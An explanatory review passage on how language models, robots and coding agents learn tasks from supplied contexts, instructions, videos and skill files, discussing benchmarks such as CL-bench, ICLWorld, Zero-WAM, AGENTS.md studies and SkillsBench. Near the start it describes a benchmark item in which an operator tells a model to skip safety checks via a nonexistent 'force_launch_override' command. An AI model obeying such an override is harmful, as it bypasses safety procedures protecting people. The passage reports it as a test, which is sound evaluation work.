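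Dou and colleagues checked that the tasks required their contexts by giving GPT-5.1 a random 1,000 of the tasks without them. It solved 0.9%, so the contexts are necessary. This does not prove that everything in the contexts was new, because one detail that the model cannot guess is enough to make a task unsolvable without its context.

One context is the documentation for an imaginary drone delivery system, SkyNet Logistics. The model must turn an operator's requests into a sequence of documented commands and refuse unsafe requests. The operator wants drone D-998 to take hazardous material to Sector 4 in gusting wind, and tells the model to skip the safety checks with a command called force_launch_override. The documentation contains no such command, and it requires an airspace request before every flight. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the nonexistent command, but its alternative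 left out the airspace request and did not fill in the drone or the sector. The response met two of the four criteria, so it failed the task.

### The scores and what lowers them

The ten models that Dou and colleagues tested solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%. More reasoning helped only a little: GPT-5.1 scored 21.2% at its lowest reasoning setting and 23.7% at its highest. According to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest, GPT-5.4 led with 27.9% as of 24 May 2026, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was eighth of 36 models with 20.8%. Those figures predate the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The tasks have been public since February, so later models may have been trained on them.

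A model can learn a lot from the text and still score low on CL-bench, because an answer counts only if it meets all of its task's criteria. The specialists wrote 31,607 yes-or-no criteria, an average of 16.6 per task. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1, at a medium reasoning setting, met 76% of the criteria but solved only 22.6% of the tasks.

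If a model had a 76% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, it would solve only about 1% of tasks with 17 criteria. GPT-5.1 solved a much larger share of tasks, partly because some have few criteria and probably also because its misses were concentrated in certain tasks. It missed exactly one criterion in 281 tasks, and counting those as solved would raise its score to only about 37%.

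Whether the strict rule is reasonable depends on the criterion. A flight plan without the airspace request is useless, however good the rest is, but an answer that gives the right number without explaining an assumption may still be useful.

Strict scoring also magnifies grading errors. A grader that wrongly rejected just 1% of the criteria an answer meets would fail about 16% of perfect answers to a task with 17 criteria. Wrongly accepting unmet criteria would let some bad answers pass. GPT-5.1 graded all the answers, and it agreed with two other models more than 90% of the time. People who checked its grading of 100 answers also found it more than 90% accurate.

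Nobody knows how well people would do. Dou and colleagues did not test people, because the specialists who wrote the material already know the answers and others may lack the background to understand it. They suggest giving novices a fixed time to study a context. Until someone does this, the scores can rank models but can't show how far they are from human performance.

### Applying a rule and inferring one

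In three of CL-bench's four categories, the context mostly states the knowledge, rules or procedures that the model needs. In the fourth, the model has to find a pattern in data or work within a simulated environment.

| Category | Example of what the context supplies | Average prompt (tokens) | GPT-5.1 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge reasoning | A fictional country's law | 8,300 | 25.3% | 17.9% |
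| Rule system application | The rules of a new game or programming language | 12,200 | 23.7% | 17.3% |
| Procedural task execution | A product manual | 8,500 | 23.8% | 18.5% |
| Empirical discovery and simulation | Measurements of moving electrons | 16,700 | 18.1% | 11.8% |

Dou and colleagues conclude that models find it harder to infer a law from data than to apply a stated one. They may be right, but the table is poor evidence for this, and even poorer evidence that instructions work better than examples. No rule in the benchmark appears in both forms, so the categories differ in subject and difficulty as well as in how they present the rule. The fourth category also has the longest prompts, and length alone lowers scores. Most models solved 25% to 35% of tasks with contexts under 4,000 tokens, but only 5% to 10% of those with contexts over 32,000.

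The scores within the categories don't fit the conclusion well either. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks based on experimental data, more than its average for any category with stated rules. Its low score for the fourth category came from the other tasks in it, which involve observational data or simulated environments. Every model solved more than 29% of the stated-rule tasks about laws and regulations, while most solved under 15% of those about invented mathematics. This difference is more than twice the gap of about 6 points between the fourth category and the others.

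A model can also fail a data task for reasons unrelated to inference. In one such task, GPT-5.2 had to work out the angle at which an electron entered a magnetic field from a list of its positions. It calculated the angle correctly but failed because it did not justify the direction it assumed for the field or give the units of the positions. The prompt also gave detailed instructions on how to answer, so this task, too, mixed data with stated rules.

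Raw measurements, such as a table of electron positions, are not demonstrations because they contain no finished answer to imitate. ICLWorld makes a fairer comparison by presenting each rule both in words and through a demonstration.

### Requirements that models miss

Dou and colleagues sorted the failed answers by type of error, and some had more than one. Depending on the model, 55% to 66% of the failed answers ignored something in the context, 60% to 66% misused something in it, and 33% to 46% broke a formatting rule. Better models ignored less of the context but misused it about as often as the others.

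In July 2026, Zhong and colleagues divided the criteria into content, meaning the facts an answer has to state, and local specifications, meaning rules about its form, order, checks or completeness. In one of their examples, a model has to find anomalies in a stream of events. Noticing that an event number is missing counts as content, while the context's rule that the log must then contain the exact words Sequence_Gap_Warning is a specification. They found that 55% of all criteria concern specifications and 23% concern content, while the rest were unclear.

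Zhong and colleagues traced 95.5% of the required items to the context, usually to an explicit statement, and judged only 0.4% impossible to derive from it. But only 23% could be inferred from the user's question, so a model that searches the context for whatever the question mentions will miss many of them. This may be why none of twelve existing methods for searching long texts or revising answers improved GPT-5.1's score by more than a point.

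In the tasks that GPT-5.1 failed by a single criterion, three-quarters of the missed criteria were specifications, largely because specifications are so common. GPT-5.1 met them about as often as it met criteria in general (about 77%, averaged over the types that Zhong and colleagues list, compared with 76%). It met 81% of the specifications about checks and unusual cases, but only 66% of those that required complete coverage.

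A sister benchmark, CL-bench Life, shows the same problem with real-life material such as group chats and game records. In one task, a user pastes in fifty chess games and mentions being uncomfortable with chess notation. Two turns later, the user asks which moves would have been better, and all four models tested replied in chess notation. Qi, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Ask Before You Answer* that these models met 81% of the criteria whose wording mostly appeared in the final request but only 67% of the others. All four were newer than the first models tested on CL-bench, yet they solved only 14.6% of the tasks on average.

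### Writing the requirements down first

If models overlook requirements that they could find, it should help to have them list the requirements before answering. Zhong and colleagues tested this with a four-step procedure:

1. The model reads the context and the task, and writes a list of what a valid answer must do.
2. It drafts an answer with the list in its prompt.
3. It checks the draft against each item.
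4. It repairs whatever the check found wrong.

The model never sees the benchmark's criteria for the task. *Compile, Don't Memorize* (Qi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea with a system that converts each context into a structured list of rules, exact terms, prohibitions and output formats, then writes short programs to check some of them. If these programs find at least two violations in a draft, the model corrects it. The table shows the share of CL-bench tasks solved with each method.

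| Model | Method | Direct answer | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Written list | 22.6% | 28.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Written list | 16.1% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Written list | 14.1% | 19.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Rules and checking programs | 15.4% | 21.4% |
| GLM-5 | Rules and checking programs | 16.1% | 21.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Rules and checking programs | 15.0% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Rules and checking programs | 11.9% | 12.4% |

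The content of the written list contributed to the gains, which extra computation alone does not explain. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the list with one from a different task, GPT-5.1 did worse than with no list. When they spent the same amount of computation on general criticism of the draft, the model's score returned to its starting level.

These lists covered 94% of the specifications in the benchmark's criteria, yet GPT-5.1 failed most tasks. With the full procedure, it met 81% of all criteria, up from 76%. Finding the requirements is therefore only part of the difficulty, since a model can list a requirement and still not meet it.

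The method with checking programs helped most where the context states its rules. Kimi K2.5's score rose from 13.4% to 21.2% on rule systems and from 17.2% to 26.1% on procedures. On tasks with data or simulations, all four models did slightly or considerably worse with the method, and Qwen3-Next-80B's score fell from 10.6% to 4.5%. A program that checks stated rules can't supply a law the model has yet to discover, and a long list of other requirements may distract the model from searching for one. Kimi K2.5 also used about three times as many tokens per task with the method.

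On CL-bench Life, Qi and colleagues had models turn the request into questions about the context before answering. This raised the average share of tasks they solved from 14.6% to 21.0%. In a closer study of one model, almost nine-tenths of the gain came from the steps before the answer, and checking the answer afterwards added little.

### The same task under three rules

A model might satisfy an invented rule because the rule happens to match what it would have done anyway. *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving each task three versions with the same goal and starting situation but different rules, so an agent that always acts the same way can satisfy at most one.

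In one task, an agent must open a safe cell on each of several Minesweeper boards. Depending on the version, it must choose the safe cell whose neighbouring clues have the smallest sum, the one with the most unopened neighbours, or the one closest to the upper-left corner. In another task, the agent rewrites messages to customers in one of three capitalization patterns, such as a lowercase first letter followed by capitals.

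The benchmark, released in November 2026, has 110 computer tasks and 50 tasks with a simulated two-armed robot at a table. Liu and colleagues built all the websites, the desktop and the simulator, and a program checks the final state of each run. The agent gets the rule either as a written description or as a video of someone applying it. The table shows how often six models succeeded with each form, counting only runs with the third version of each rule.

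| Model | Computer, text | Computer, video | Robot, text | Robot, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.8% | 81.8% | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.5% | 77.3% | 24.0% | 28.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 35.5% | 28.2% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 33.6% | 29.1% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 28.2% | 24.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.6% | 14.5% | 12.0% | 4.0% |

Liu and colleagues also tested three of the models on 54 of the tasks without giving them any rule. GPT-6 Astra, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded on 3% to 8% of the computer tasks and none of the robot tasks. The few successes were lucky guesses. For example, all three models merged conflicting records by keeping the newer value of each field, which happened to be the rule.

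The third version was the easiest for GPT-6 Astra on computer tasks, so the main results overstate its performance. When it learned the rules from video, it succeeded on 76% of the computer tasks in the subset under the third version but only 49% under each of the others, and it solved 38% of the tasks under all three versions. The third version was the hardest for GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Both succeeded on 30% of the tasks under the first version, so they were closer to GPT-6 Astra there than in the table.

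An agent's habits probably explain some of these differences. In the number puzzle 2048, models did much better when the rule was to maximise the score, the usual goal, than when it was to keep the largest tile in a corner.

### Written rules and video demonstrations

The two strongest models on computer tasks performed almost equally well whether the rule came as text or as video. The other four scored an average of 6 points higher with text.

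Text's advantage over video also depended on the type of rule. It was about 10 points for rules about which procedure to follow, 8 for how to label items, and 5 for which items to select. For rules about format, order or arrangement, video did as well as text or slightly better. A video directly shows the final arrangement of some blocks, but when someone selects items, the agent has to guess why they chose them. Labelled examples can be ambiguous in the same way. Poor video reading alone would not explain the pattern, because it should also have hurt performance on visible arrangements.

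An agent can also succeed by copying a demonstration without learning the rule. On 13 easy computer tasks, Liu and colleagues tested agents first in the same situation as the demonstration video, then with new items. With video, the four weaker models' success rate fell from 85% to 46% on the new items, so they had often been copying the demonstrated actions. The two strongest models stayed above 85%. With written rules, which contain no actions to copy, average success across the six models barely changed.

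Rules learned in one environment also worked in another. When Liu and colleagues moved 37 computer tasks to programs with a different layout and style, the two strongest models' combined success rate changed by less than 3 percentage points with either form of the rule.

### Knowing the rule and carrying it out

Before each run in one experiment, the agents answered a multiple-choice question about the rule they had just seen on video. GPT-6 Astra answered 97% of these questions correctly for computer tasks and 98% for robot tasks, but it completed only 58% of the computer tasks and 20% of the robot tasks. GLM-5.3-Flash answered every robot question correctly but completed only 6% of the robot tasks. Choosing a rule from a list is easier than working it out unaided, so the multiple-choice scores probably overstate how well the agents understood the rules. Even so, most of the failures came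 after an agent had identified the rule.

In one robot task, GPT-6 Astra had to load four coloured blocks into a box in a set order. It named the order correctly, so a clearer instruction would not have helped with what went wrong next. It lowered the first block, could not get it to settle into place, and gave up after several attempts to grasp it again.

Computer tasks require no such dexterity, but most of them involve more than applying the rule. On the easy tasks, where the agent only has to apply the rule to several items, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 89% of the time whether the rule was given as text or video. On the hard tasks, where the rule is one step in a job that spans several programs, the agent succeeded 51% of the time with text and 62% with video. A failure on a hard task may therefore come from a part of the job that the invented rule does not affect.

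## Robots and software agents working from written instructions

A robot or software agent has to turn an instruction into a series of actions, and each action changes the situation for the next. An early mistake can therefore ruin a task that the system understood, as often happened in ICLWorld. Results on these tasks are harder to interpret than scores for written answers, but the tasks are closer to the work people want to delegate.

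### From a sentence to a movement

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a sentence, such as "put the cup in the box", and produces a robot's next movements. A movement can be written as seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its angles, and one that opens or closes it. Developers train these models on recordings of robots at work, each with a sentence that describes the task. In the notation for cross-task models, M(I, x) = y, the sentence is I, the images are x and the movements are y. Some of the models start from a pretrained model of language and images, which may be able to recognise a cup but has not been trained to move one.

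Most robot benchmarks test instance-level generalisation. For example, a robot that has practised closing a drawer is tested on a drawer of a different colour or in a different scene. *Exploring the Limits of Vision-Language-Action Manipulations in Cross-task Generalization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduced AGNOSTOS, a simulated benchmark that tests task-level generalisation. It has 18 training tasks, with 200 demonstrations of each, and 23 new tasks described only by a sentence, without demonstrations. Thirteen of the new tasks (Level 1) share a kind of object with the training tasks, such as cups, or a kind of motion, such as stacking. The other ten (Level 2) share neither. Each model attempted every new task 75 times.

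| Model | Preparation | Level 1 | Level 2 | All 23 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerAct | Trained only on the 18 tasks | 19.0% | 7.6% | 14.0% |
| OpenVLA | Trained on large robot datasets, then on the 18 tasks | 16.9% | about 9% | 13.6% |
| π0 | Trained on large robot datasets, then on the 18 tasks | 21.7% | about 12% | 17.5% |
| X-ICM, 7 billion parameters | Language model with demonstrations in its prompt | 28.6% | 16.9% | 23.5% |
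| X-ICM, 72 billion parameters | Language model with demonstrations in its prompt | 37.6% | 20.3% | 30.1% |

π0 did best among the existing models, but a few tasks account for much of its average. It succeeded 85% of the time on a task with a fridge and never on the tasks with a toilet and an umbrella. At Level 2, it succeeded 97% of the time on one task, labelled "USB", and averaged under 3% on the other nine. Most of the other models also did well on the USB task, so it was probably just easy. PerAct, which had no robot data beyond the 18 tasks, came within three points of π0 at Level 1. All the extra recordings that π0 had trained on had apparently done little to prepare it for new tasks.

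X-ICM, the researchers' own method, uses an ordinary language model to choose the robot's movements. A program first writes each training demonstration as text, including its instruction, the coordinates of the objects and the main movements. A block's position might be written as [52, 50, 19] and a movement as [53, 57, 17, 0, 36, 53, 0]. For a new task, the program picks the 18 demonstrations that seem most similar and puts them in the prompt, followed by the new instruction and object coordinates. The language model then writes the movements as numbers.

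The larger version of X-ICM succeeded at least once on every new task, while each of the earlier models never succeeded on eight or more. Choosing the demonstrations at random lowered its overall score from 30.1% to 25.2%, which means that much of its ability did not depend on finding demonstrations that closely matched the task. The comparison with π0 is uneven because the simulator gave X-ICM the objects' exact positions, whereas π0 had to work from images.

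### What a sentence leaves out

The instruction "Open the microwave" leaves out where to grip the door, which way it swings and how far to pull before letting go, details a person fills in from experience. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Zero-WAM* that spatial constraints and intermediate steps are cumbersome to put into words, and that even a detailed instruction doesn't let a robot see how the scene should change. Their robot system, Zero-WAM, can therefore take a video of a person doing the task as its instruction.

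Zero-WAM works in two steps, which it repeats until the task is over:

1. One part of the model looks at the human video and the robot's recent camera images, and generates a short video of what the robot's cameras should see next.
2. Another part works out which movements would make that happen.

The second part has no direct access to the human video. A video of a person's hand shows what should happen to the objects, but not how a robot's arm should move.

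Training such a system requires pairs of recordings in which a person and a robot do the same task, and few exist. The researchers used AI models to turn robot recordings into videos of human hands, which gave them 74,200 pairs covering 8,600 tasks. Because the model could often predict the robot's next moment from the last few, they also had to stop it from ignoring the human video. They added a training objective that made the model predict several later moments as well, which are harder to predict from the robot's recent movements.

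They then trained the system on 43 tasks from a simulator of two-armed robots and tested it on seven others, including opening a microwave, stamping a seal and stacking three blocks. The table compares Zero-WAM with variants of it and with two systems that take sentences as input. Each figure is an average over the seven tasks.

| System | Instruction | Robot pretraining | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
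| WAN-Action | Sentence | None | 11.0% |
| LingBot-VA | Sentence | Large robot datasets | 17.5% |
| Zero-WAM without robot pretraining | Video | None | 36.4% |
| Zero-WAM without the extra objective | Video | Balanced by task | 28.6% |
| Zero-WAM trained without human videos | Sentence | Balanced by task | 39.4% |
| Zero-WAM | Video | Balanced by task | 47.0% |

Zero-WAM beat LingBot-VA by 29.5 points, but the video accounts for only part of the gap. The variant trained without human videos beat LingBot-VA by 22 points, and both worked from sentences. Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to how they sampled the pretraining data. Robot datasets contain many recordings of the same few tasks, so the team limited how many it used from each task and drew on more than 6,000 tasks. Most of these recordings had also been in LingBot-VA's pretraining. Like the small networks that learned to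 apply rewriting rules, the robot seems to have benefited more from varied tasks than from repetition.

The remaining 7.5 points do not cleanly measure video against words either, because the extra objective applied only to training with videos. Without that objective, the video version scored 28.6%, well below the 39.4% of the version that used sentences. Although the videos were more informative than the sentences, they evidently helped little because the model had learned to act without using them.

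Video shows its largest advantage in the comparison between WAN-Action and the Zero-WAM variant without robot pretraining. Both started from the same video generator and trained only on the 43 tasks, and the one with human videos scored 25 points higher. That model presumably kept the extra objective, so even this gain may not come entirely from the videos. Still, video seems to help most when the robot has little experience of its own to fill in what a sentence omits.

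Two other differences limit the comparison with the outside systems. Zero-WAM kept training on its pretraining data while it learned the simulator's tasks, whereas WAN-Action and LingBot-VA trained on the simulator's tasks alone and may have lost some of their general ability. The test videos also came from the same process as the training videos, which starts from a recording of a robot, so they may match what a robot can do more closely than a video filmed at home would.

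The 39.4% score from language alone is strong, at more than twice LingBot-VA's score on the same tasks. A sentence gives both systems the same information, so the wording can't have been the main reason LingBot-VA scored lower. The result is also hard to classify as learning a new task from an instruction. The seven tasks were absent from the simulator's training set, but the 6,000 pretraining tasks could well have included placing a cup somewhere or opening a door.

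Zero-WAM's lead was smaller in absolute terms on a real robot, where the researchers tested new combinations and arrangements of objects instead of new tasks. In 30 attempts at each kind of task, Zero-WAM placed objects in containers 16 times, compared with 13 for LingBot-VA, which had a detailed written description. That difference could easily be chance. Zero-WAM moved three objects in the right order 10 times, compared with 3 for LingBot-VA, and inserted two table legs 5 times, compared with 0. These two tasks depend on an order or on exact locations, which a video shows directly. In ICLWorld's robot tasks, by contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra did only slightly better with video than with text.

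### Instruction files for coding agents

Software agents avoid the problem of describing a movement because their actions are text. A coding agent is a language model that can read a project's files, edit them and run commands. Many developers now add a file of standing instructions for agents, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which describes how the project is organised, how to test it and which conventions to follow. More than 60,000 public projects have such a file. The agent reads it along with a description of its particular task.

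Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether these files help agents fix bugs and add features. They collected 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written such a file. Four agents attempted each task without a file, with the developers' file, and with a file written by the agent's own model. The agents also attempted 300 tasks from SWE-bench, an older benchmark of popular projects. Those projects had no such files, so the agents attempted each task without a file and with a model-written one. An attempt counted as successful if its code passed a set of tests.

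| File | Tasks | Change in success | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | 300 from popular projects | −0.5 points | +20% |
| Written by a model | 138 from lesser-known projects | −2 points | +23% |
| Written by developers | 138 from lesser-known projects | +2.4 points | about +19% |

None of these changes in success is statistically significant. The developers' files did significantly better than the model-written ones (p = 0.038), but this was one of four such comparisons, so the evidence is modest. The increases in cost were more consistent. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost an average of $1.33 per task on the lesser-known projects with a model-written file, compared with $1.15 without one.

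The agents did act on the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. They also ran more tests and searched more of the project, and GPT-5.2 used 14% to 22% more reasoning tokens. This extra work explains the cost. It also shows that agents can follow instructions without a measurable improvement in their success rate, which was less clear from the older experiments with misleading templates.

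Project overviews were the least useful part of the instruction files. Agents given an overview took about as many steps to reach the relevant files as agents without one, presumably because they could explore the project themselves. GPT-5.1 mini took longer because it searched for the instruction file and reread it, sometimes repeatedly, although the text was already in its prompt. Files written by stronger models were no better overall, and a file's length made no significant difference.

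The study's design may also have limited how much the files could help. Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite each task in the lesser-known projects as a detailed specification so that the result could be tested. Ordinary requests are often vaguer, so a file that records what the developers usually want might help more. The tests also check whether the code works, while many instructions in the files concern style or choice of tools, so an agent that used the wrong tool could still pass. And because Python is so common in pretraining data, the models may already have learned much of what the files contain. The researchers recommend that the files include only requirements the agent could not find elsewhere in the project.

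Other evidence is inconclusive. Khatri's *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) compares putting the whole file in the prompt with pointing the agent to pages it can look up. It also mentions a study of OpenAI's Codex agents that found reductions in time and token use, in contrast to the 20% increase, but did not control for how the file reached the agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a review of practice, lists the studies by Khatri and by Gloaguen and colleagues as null or conflicting results.

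### Written skills

A skill file describes how to do a kind of work, such as analysing laboratory data, and an agent can load it when needed. Its folder may also contain scripts, templates and worked examples. Anthropic introduced the format in 2025, and by spring 2026 there were about two million skills. Half of them had instructions shorter than about 1,200 tokens.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of human-written skills on 87 tasks in eight fields. Most of the tasks would take a specialist one to four hours, and a program checks the result. The researchers tested 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, with and without the skills. Skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4 to 26 percentage points.

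| Field | Without skills | With skills | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 42.0% | 70.8% | 28.8 |
| Media production | 23.3% | 47.4% | 24.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 29.5% | 48.4% | 18.9 |
| Finance and economics | 19.1% | 33.3% | 14.2 |
| Software engineering | 37.6% | 49.2% | 11.6 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 45.7% | 55.4% | 9.7 |

The differences between fields fit the idea that an instruction helps to the extent that it adds something the model lacks. Instructions helped least in software engineering and mathematics, which pretraining covers well. A skill for processing scientific signals is more likely to contain a procedure or file format that the model would not have produced on its own. On one intrusion-detection task, the success rate rose from zero to 81.5%.

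The average gain of 16.6 points probably overstates how much skills help in general, though. The researchers rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, so the benchmark contains few tasks where an instruction file would have no effect. They also rejected skills that gave away a task's answer, but that guards against a different problem. Some of the benefit may come from the scripts in the folders instead of the written guidance, since the most helpful skills often included working code with suitable settings. The study also had no control in which agents received irrelevant text of the same length.

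Shorter guidance worked better than comprehensive guidance. Compact and standard-length skills raised success by 19 and 21.5 points, whereas comprehensive documentation raised it by 0.7. Tasks that came with four or more skills gained 10 points, compared with 18 or 19 for tasks with fewer. These comparisons are between different tasks, and people may write more documentation for harder ones, so the results do not prove that cutting a long skill would help. But they are consistent with the CL-bench results, in which models often missed requirements in long contexts.

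Skills lowered success on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. In the cases Li and colleagues examined, the skill prescribed a needlessly heavy procedure, replaced a better method the agent would otherwise have used, or directed it to a program it couldn't debug. Each skill described a correct way to do the job but not when to use a simpler one. The researchers suggest that a skill should state how much effort it is expected to take, the limits of its use and an alternative that takes less effort.

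Agents that wrote their own skills before starting scored 8 to 12 points lower than agents with none. Some never found the skills they had written, some spent effort writing skills when they needed it for the task, and some followed wrong advice that they had stated confidently. In the Bayesian account, such a description has low reliability, and the agent had no way to detect this. GPT-4.1's cheat sheets worked better, but they summarised over a hundred solved problems, whereas an agent that writes a skill from its own knowledge has no new information to put in it.

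In practice, agents also have to choose from whatever skills someone has installed. SkillsBench supplied suitable skills with each task and left agents to find them, which they usually did. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) describes a harder test in which agents search a whole library and may remember earlier work. The design, which includes tasks from materials science and biology, is public, but results are not yet available.

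### Results from everyday work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied widely with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of a model, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code to run one. Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of computation a day.

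Collecting thousands of labelled examples is impractical for a job that takes an afternoon and may never come up again. A success rate near one half on such jobs is good evidence that instructions are useful for many kinds of work, which a benchmark with a single format can't provide. But it is weak evidence of how the agents succeed, because the tasks may closely resemble code and experiments in the models' training data. Agents also read existing files and error messages as they work, and the files may contain worked examples of the task. There is no way to tell how much the wording of the request contributed without runs in which someone changes or removes part of it.

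The staff also decide which tasks to give the agents. The rise from 23% to 46% may partly reflect better choices, if staff have learned what agents are good at, or it may understate the agents' improvement, if staff now give them harder work.

The research group Epoch AI avoided this problem by choosing the tasks first. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes jobs that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Epoch graded models by the standards it applies to people, and the two leaders in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports November tests of six models, none of which met the standard for an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 came closest, averaging 82%, compared with 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The two score about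 the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks, so benchmark scores did not predict how well they would do this work.

Epoch's conclusion is compatible with OpenAI's figure, because work can be useful without being as good as an employee's. Many of the weaknesses Hong found are also not, strictly speaking, failures to follow instructions. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. A request to plan a project rarely includes a reminder to look beyond the first idea, which employees learn to do from colleagues and earlier work. The models may have lacked either the judgement to work this way or the information every employee has about what is expected. Giving the same written request to a capable outsider would help to distinguish these explanations. On one task, analysing a data centre, two Claude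 models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor.
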